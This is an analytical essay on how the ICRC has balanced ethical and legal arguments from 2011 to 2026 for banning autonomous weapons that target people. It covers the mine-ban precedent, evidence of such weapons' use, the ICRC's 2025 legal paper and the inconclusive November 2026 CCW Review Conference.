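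### The mine ban as a precedent

The ICRC points to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 as a precedent. The convention prohibits states from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring mines designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It does not cover mines that a soldier detonates on command, or mines designed to be set off by vehicles. The convention therefore draws much the same distinctions as the ICRC's proposal, based on whether a person chooses the victim and whether the weapon responds to people or to vehicles. By permitting anti-vehicle mines, states have already accepted a line that leaves people inside vehicles unprotected.

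Most states banned anti-personnel mines after deciding that weaker measures were not enough. The ICRC recounts that states agreed on restrictions in 1980 and strengthened them in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could remain active. The ICRC now proposes similar limits on area and duration for AWS that target objects. The history of mines supports its view that such limits may be inadequate when people trigger the weapon.

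The ban on anti-personnel mines is a weaker precedent for the ethical argument, because states banned them for their indiscriminate effects. The munition that searches for riflemen is more selective than a mine and stops after twenty minutes. It might still kill the wrong people, but the record of mines does not show how often.

The other precedents the ICRC cites have a similar limit. States have banned blinding lasers, exploding bullets for use against people, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. They remain free to develop lasers and explosive ammunition for use against objects. But these bans concern particular injuries, and an AWS may cause the same wounds as any other weapon. The precedents therefore show that states can regulate weapons differently for use against people and against objects, but not that states have ever accepted the ICRC's ethical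 reason for doing so.

### States that left the mine ban

The mine ban is also less secure than it was when the ICRC cited it in 2021. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the convention because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, and in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention's operation instead.

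These states have a military reason to want anti-personnel AWS too. In 2021 the ICRC listed "automated area denial" among the advantages that proponents claim for AWS, and compared it to the reason for laying minefields. A small army with a long border could use either mines or AWS to stop infantry without stationing soldiers along all of it. It might argue that an autonomous gun is more humane than a mine, because soldiers can switch it off and take it away after the war.

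The withdrawals show that a state may abandon a ban when it feels threatened by a neighbour that never accepted it, but they do not show that the ethical objection to mines or AWS is mistaken. The departing governments said they would continue to respect IHL, so they rejected the special ban while accepting the general law. A government that opposes a ban on anti-personnel AWS could take the same position.

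The ICRC can reply that this is why states should act early. In its 2025 paper, it argues that anti-personnel mines persist because military powers will not give them up before their adversaries do. It considers the preventive bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers more successful. This is a good argument for banning anti-personnel AWS soon, but an early ban would not stop a state from leaving later if a rival developed the weapon.

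### Whether armies have used AWS against people

The argument for acting early depends on the premise that armies do not yet use AWS to target people. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no AWS used this way except landmines, though it noted that companies had already offered autonomous versions of sentry guns. Landmines are a large exception, because armies have used them against people for generations and the withdrawals from the mine ban make further use more likely.

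The evidence on weapons other than mines is inconclusive, even with the UN panel's 2021 report on drone attacks in Libya. In 2025 the ICRC cited that report in a footnote about military trends, including the growing range of targets. In the same paper, it wrote that armies use AWS "against objects rather than persons", without its earlier qualification that this was true as far as it knew.

In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) writes that armies have so far deployed AWS "primarily" against military objectives by nature, but that better sensors and AI are beginning to change this. In March 2026 the ICRC warned of a trend towards loosening the constraints on where and against what armies may use AWS. Neither statement settles whether an AWS other than a mine has targeted people.

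Reports from the war in Ukraine are also hard to interpret because it may be unclear whether a person or the drone selected the target. Some drones complete their approach automatically after an operator has picked the target, which helps when jamming cuts the communication link. The ICRC does not count a weapon as an AWS merely because it can lock on to a target that a person has chosen. But the same drone might also have a mode in which it selects targets by itself. The wreckage may not show which mode the drone was in, and the army that launched it usually controls any records that would show this.

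The public evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the ICRC's, namely that there is no confirmed case of an AWS other than a mine selecting and attacking a person. The ethical argument for a ban does not depend on this claim, but the political argument partly does. If armies have already used such weapons, states can no longer ban them before anyone relies on them, and will have to persuade armies to give them up, as they did with mines.

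## Ethics and law in the ICRC's documents from 2011 to 2026

The ICRC has raised ethical and legal concerns since it first wrote about autonomous weapons. In its 2011 report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts, it mainly asked whether anyone could program such a weapon to comply with IHL. It also wrote that the weapons would raise ethical and societal issues for states to consider before deploying them. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, and in 2021 it said those limits should aim for civilian protection, compliance with IHL and ethical acceptability.

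The ICRC's reasons for limiting the targeting of people are a better measure of how much it relies on ethics than a list of its concerns, which doesn't show which concern supports which rule. Of the ICRC's proposals, this one depends most on ethics. In 2018 the ICRC's reasons for it were almost entirely ethical, and in 2021 it put ethics first and law second. Since then, its reasons have varied from text to text.

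### Appeals and speeches from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* quotes their call for "clear international red lines". They used an ethical argument to identify what states should ban, describing the targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that nobody should cross. But they gave a legal reason for needing a treaty. General rules already apply to autonomous weapons, but they are not enough because, they wrote, "States can hold different views about how these general rules apply".

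In March 2024 the ICRC sent Guterres its views on how states could draft the rules in a binding treaty. In a speech that June, published by the ICRC, Spoljaric called on states to make IHL a priority and presented the proposed treaty as part of that effort. She warned that armies were likely to use AWS against more kinds of target, for longer, and with fewer chances for people to intervene.

In its September 2025 speech *UN Security Council*, the ICRC asked states to regulate military AI according to its likely compliance with IHL "and ethical principles".

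### The legal paper of October 2025

The ICRC came closest to making a purely legal case in its 22-page position paper of October 2025. The paper placed ethical concerns outside its scope, adding that states must address them "in addition to satisfying legal requirements". It also excluded the Martens Clause, the difficulty of holding users to account, and the use of autonomous weapons in policing, and it does not use the word "dignity". Because it omits most of the ICRC's 2018 argument, the paper is a good test of how much of the ICRC's case can rest on law alone.

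The ICRC's argument against targeting people with autonomous weapons starts from the rule of distinction. When users activate such a weapon, they must satisfy this rule for every strike that may follow. The ICRC concludes that they may direct the weapon only at types of target whose legal classification "will likely remain stable" between activation and strike. It finds the use of autonomous weapons against humans "difficult if not impossible to reconcile" with this requirement because people's behaviour in battle varies so much.

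In one of the paper's examples, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. In another, a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. A sensor could easily misclassify the soldier's approach as an attack.

This is firmer language than in 2021, when the ICRC found it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations. It repeated that sentence in 2025, so the paper contains both a claim about risk and a claim about whether such attacks are compatible with the law at all. The ICRC does not call every use of AWS against people unlawful, though it does say this of unpredictable AWS, which it considers indiscriminate by nature.

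The ICRC also relies on the prohibition on denying quarter, which Article 36 had raised in 2019. According to the ICRC, an army may violate the rule if its weapons select people as targets without being able to recognise a clear surrender or tell that someone is unconscious, wounded or sick. The danger is greatest with swarms or other large-scale use, because the army could expect repeated strikes on soldiers already hors de combat.

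This gives the ICRC a legal reason to protect soldiers, to whom it considered the dignity argument particularly relevant in 2018. But the rule protects them only once they have surrendered or can no longer fight, so it does not cover an able-bodied conscript who has not surrendered but whom a human soldier might have spared. A government can also reply that artillery shells cannot detect surrender either, and that not every bombardment denies quarter. The ICRC allows for this by writing that a violation depends on "the circumstances and manner of use".

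The duty to take precautions gives human intervention a more direct legal basis. The ICRC argues that using an AWS does not excuse attackers from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If an army has a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, or leaves time to warn civilians, the law may require the army to use that weapon instead.

Part of the ethical preference for human judgement thus becomes a legal duty, but the duty protects only civilians and applies only where human intervention would reduce harm to them. An army that could prove its AWS harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives could cite the same duty as a reason to use the system.

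### Whether better machines could satisfy the law

Much of the ICRC's 2025 argument depends on what machines cannot do. It writes that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender, and that numbers in a target profile cannot capture judgements about who is protected. A sceptic can point out that a machine-learning system does not need a programmer to list every case, and might one day learn to recognise surrender from examples.

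The ICRC can reply that its two proposed bans reinforce each other. A simple target profile is easy to explain but too crude to recognise a wounded soldier. A learned model may be able to recognise one, but if its users can't understand how it works, the ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would cover it. The ICRC also notes that users may be able to predict a complex swarm's performance only as probabilities, and doubts that this would let a commander limit the swarm's effects as the law requires.

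At present this leaves little room for a lawful anti-personnel autonomous weapon. It would leave more if engineers built a system that was both perceptive and explainable, or if states accepted thorough testing in place of an explanation.

The ICRC's claim that people must determine whether an attack is lawful seems to depend less on technology, since better software cannot take over a commander's legal duty. For this claim, the paper cites the ICRC's 2019 report on contemporary armed conflicts and its 2020 commentary on the guiding principles of the CCW's expert group.

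The ICRC accepts that machines can perform "certain technical tasks", but says a person must assess whether those processes are sufficient for the attack to comply with IHL. The paper gives no clear reason why a commander with excellent evidence that a weapon recognises surrender and injury could not judge the process sufficient. If that is allowed, the legal objection to targeting people with autonomous weapons could weaken as machines improve, even though humans would remain responsible.

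### The ethics that remains in the paper

The ICRC left ethics out of the legal analysis but included it in the recommendations. In the section on targeting people, it mentions "serious ethical concerns" and refers readers in a footnote to its 2018 and 2021 texts for an explanation. The same footnote cites 2022 working papers on the importance of ethics for regulation from China, the Non-Aligned Movement, and two groups of states, one including Argentina and the other Australia. Ethical concern was therefore not limited to campaigners or to one bloc of states.

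The paper gives the ground for banning anti-personnel AWS in three places, and the answers differ slightly:

- At the end of the section on people, the ICRC recommends the ban "based notably on these considerations", which are legal, and adds that it would match present military practice.
- In its discussion of earlier treaties, it repeats the formula of 2021, in which ethical considerations to safeguard humanity come before the rules of IHL.
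- In the final list of what a treaty must contain, it cites the significant risk of IHL violations first, and then the weapons' "unacceptability" from an ethical perspective.

The order changes within a few pages, so it probably doesn't mean much. But ethics remains a separate ground for this ban, while the ICRC again gives only legal reasons for banning unpredictable AWS.

Ethics also helps explain why states need new rules. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The ICRC writes that its recommendations are grounded in existing IHL and that a rigorous review should already lead states to impose many of the limits it proposes, so a government could reasonably ask what a treaty would add.

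The ICRC answers that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that IHL "does not hold all the answers" to the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions. It points out that states have weighed the military utility of weapons against humanitarian, legal, ethical and other risks, and have restricted weapons even where the general rules would not forbid every use. The ethical objection can therefore justify a rule that goes beyond existing law, though the ICRC does not explain in the paper how much weight the objection should have.

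The ICRC is much more direct on the web page that presents the paper, where it writes that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes "both the moral agency of the users and the human dignity" of those attacked. The ICRC had therefore kept the dignity argument but left it out of the paper, which is a legal document.

A later edition, dated December 2025, has the same scope and the same grounds for both bans. It adds an executive summary and makes editorial changes, such as correcting the number of the protocol on blinding lasers. In October 2025 the ICRC had warned that the opportunity to regulate AWS before their use in conflicts was closing. In the new edition it warns instead that patterns of development and use "may become difficult to reverse".

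In the new summary, the ICRC omits the ethical reason for the ban on targeting people and calls the rules "an urgent humanitarian and legal priority". But it warns that future practice could undermine "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". That phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which is still outside the paper's scope. The ICRC uses it only for emphasis and does not base any legal argument on it.

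### Moral and legal appeals in 2026

In a June 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to strengthen the expert group's draft text and to use the CCW's Review Conference in November to launch negotiations on a new protocol. On the paper's web page, the ICRC also appealed to self-interest, writing that new rules would give developers clarity, avoid costly redesigns and reduce legal risks.

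Spoljaric and Guterres repeated their joint call on 25 August, in stronger moral terms. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes them as warning, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". According to Arslan's report for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, *BM ve Kızılhaç, otonom silah sistemlerine yasak ve kısıtlamalar getirme çağrısını yineledi* (2026), the line was machines targeting people autonomously. Spoljaric and Guterres said the basic concerns had not changed since 2023 but the risks had grown.

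The statement, which the ICRC also published, describes the consequences of inaction in legal terms. It predicts practices that would "erode the protections international humanitarian law is meant to guarantee", and greater difficulty in establishing responsibility for violations.

Some of the moral tone may come from the UN. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that Guterres earlier called AWS "morally repugnant". But ICRC staff also made ethical arguments of their own. JURIST quotes an ICRC expert saying that anti-personnel AWS reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

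Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026) reported that on 13 November, shortly before the conference, Spoljaric said machines must not wage future wars. She rejected the claim that the new weapons are more humane and precise, and said that wars fought with the latest technology had brought indiscriminate destruction. The ICRC had made a similar argument to the Security Council in 2025, recalling that promoters once presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets.

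This record is a good reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it does not show that autonomy makes war worse. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that attributes more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure does not separate weapons that select their own targets from weapons whose operators select the targets.

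During the conference, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, made both ethical and legal arguments in an interview with the news agency AFP. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, he says that weapons aimed at people reduce them to data, and that a machine process ultimately decides who lives and who dies. His wording is less precise than the 2025 paper's, in which the ICRC insists that a human always decides to attack. Gisel also makes the legal point that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon.

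The ICRC's release of 21 November, after the conference, gives a more legal reason for the bans. According to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit AWS that carry an unacceptable risk of violating IHL, especially unpredictable ones and those that select and attack people. The Turkish report *Kızılhaç, ülkelere otonom silahlar için yasal bağlayıcı belge çağrısını yineledi* adds that the ICRC cited humanitarian, ethical and legal concerns, and wanted people never to leave life-and-death decisions to machines. Ethics is therefore a motive for regulation in the release, but the stated ground for both bans is legal. This may only be because the release is short, since the ICRC's legal paper had given both ethical and legal grounds for the ban on targeting people.

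Three days later Spoljaric addressed the Security Council. Javan Online's *کمیته بینالمللی صلیب* (2026) reports her saying, about military AI in general, that human judgement remains necessary to assess every attack, however accurate a system is and however well it complies with IHL. Since this applies even to systems that comply with IHL, the natural reading is that people have a further reason to keep judging attacks themselves, which would be an ethical one. A lawyer could instead take her to mean that IHL itself requires a human assessment.

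The table compares the grounds in the main texts.

| Text | Ground for banning or limiting AWS that target people | Ethical language |
|---|---|---|
| Report of 2018 | Loss of agency, responsibility and dignity | Dignity and the Martens Clause |
| Position and background paper of 2021 | Ethics, then IHL | Dignity, in the background paper |
| Joint appeal of 2023 | A moral line | Human control over life and death |
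| Legal paper of October 2025 | Distinction and denial of quarter in the analysis; IHL and ethics in the recommendations | Ethics and the Martens Clause named as outside its scope |
| Joint statement of August 2026 | A moral red line | Ethical concerns listed beside IHL and suffering |
| Release of 21 November 2026 | Unacceptable risk of violating IHL | Life-and-death decisions not for machines |

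Whether the ICRC argues from ethics or law is more closely related to the type of document than to its date. Its documents do not move steadily from ethics to law. Dignity was more prominent in 2018 than in most later texts, but the moral line of 2023 returned in 2026, after the legal paper.

### What states agreed in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Reports of the outcome conflict. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) stated that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations but had not settled whether the result would be binding. Mother Jones reported that the conference failed to establish binding rules and that two more years of work would follow on proposals that could be optional.

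In a release quoted by A News, the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding treaty. States instead gave the group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, adds that the group must develop the instrument by consensus.

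The word "negotiations" is accurate only in the loose sense that governments will work on a text together, as they have not committed to making it a treaty. The figure of 128 matches the number of parties to the CCW, and probably comes from the rule that all of them must consent rather than from a count of votes.

The result fell well short of what the ICRC wanted. Before the conference it had asked for binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Antena 3 reports that Russia led the opposition in Geneva and obstructed the talks from the first day, while the United States hesitated to accept a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was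 still possible.

States have not settled whether a new text on AWS would be legally binding, and this matters most for the ethical part of the ICRC's case. If they adopt a voluntary text, existing IHL will still forbid attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. But a rule against using AWS on able-bodied enemy soldiers would go beyond existing law, at least where the weapon could distinguish protected people from others. In a voluntary text, that rule would have only moral and political force.

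### Why the balance differs between texts

The ICRC cites its mandate as a reason for writing about law. It describes the 2025 paper as in line with its mission to prevent suffering by promoting and strengthening IHL "and universal humanitarian principles". The mandate explains why the ICRC publishes legal analysis and why states pay attention to it. But it also covers principles beyond the law, and the ICRC wrote the 2018 report on ethics, so the mandate cannot be the whole reason for leaving ethics out of the 2025 paper.

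The intended audience better explains when the ICRC uses legal or moral arguments. The ICRC writes that the 2025 paper supports "this aspect of States' deliberations", meaning the legal aspect, and it mentions costly redesigns when it wants to reassure governments about developers. It uses moral language mainly in joint appeals, interviews and web pages. This pattern suggests fairly strongly that the ICRC chooses its arguments to suit its readers, though the ICRC doesn't say so in any of its texts.

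Another possible motive is a search for consensus, though the evidence for this is only circumstantial. Parties to the CCW reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to AWS, and the expert group has agreed that human judgement is essential for complying with it. The ICRC quoted both in 2025, along with a statement by 70 states. Building on what governments have already accepted is easier than persuading them of a theory of dignity. However, the working papers the ICRC cites suggest that very different governments also recognise ethical concerns, and legal arguments did not persuade Russia or the United States to accept a treaty mandate.

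Finally, the ICRC may lead with law because its legal case has become stronger. That case grew more detailed, from a few lines on people's changing status in 2018 to separate arguments in 2025 based on the rules on distinction, quarter and precautions. But the added detail may be as much a result of the decision to emphasise law as a cause of it. The ICRC says it emphasises law because states disagree about it and need clarity, which suggests that the legal case is contested.

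The ICRC presented its legal paper with a web page about agency and dignity, kept ethics as a ground for its proposed ban, and returned to a moral red line the following summer. The texts therefore do not suggest that it lost confidence in ethics. Its mandate and the audience for each text explain most of the variation in how much they emphasise ethics or law.

### Whether the legal framing helps the ethical case

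Legal arguments arguably strengthen the ethical case. A government that doubts whether machines can violate human dignity may still accept that it must not attack wounded soldiers. The legal limits also protect much of what the ethical case is meant to protect. If users must limit where and for how long a weapon operates so that they can foresee its effects, they will have thought more about the people it may kill. States also find it harder to dismiss the ICRC's statements about the law than its moral claims, because they gave it the task of promoting IHL.

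The opposing view is that the legal framing makes the ban depend on technical limits that may be overcome. The warning about denial of quarter applies to weapons that are "not capable" of recognising surrender, so it would not cover a weapon that could. If such a weapon appeared, the ICRC would have to rely on an ethical argument that it has mostly restated rather than developed since 2021. Phrases such as "moral red line" and "reduce human beings to data" state the objection but do not address criticisms of it.

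The legal framing also has a political disadvantage that does not depend on future technology. Antena 3 reports that some states at the conference considered existing IHL sufficient. Those states could accept nearly all of the ICRC's legal analysis and still refuse a treaty. One answer is that states interpret IHL differently, but a government can propose resolving those differences with voluntary guidance. The ethical objection is a better answer because it identifies people whom existing law may leave unprotected.

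The first assessment is more convincing for now. No public evidence suggests that any weapon can reliably recognise surrender and injury in battle, so the legal argument supports the same ban as the ethical one and appeals to governments that the ethical one does not. The second assessment matters more for a treaty meant to last for decades. States could reduce the risk by including the ethical grounds for the ban in the treaty itself, as the preamble to the nuclear weapons treaty does. A government that later wanted an exception would then have to answer the ethical objection as well as prove that its machines had improved.
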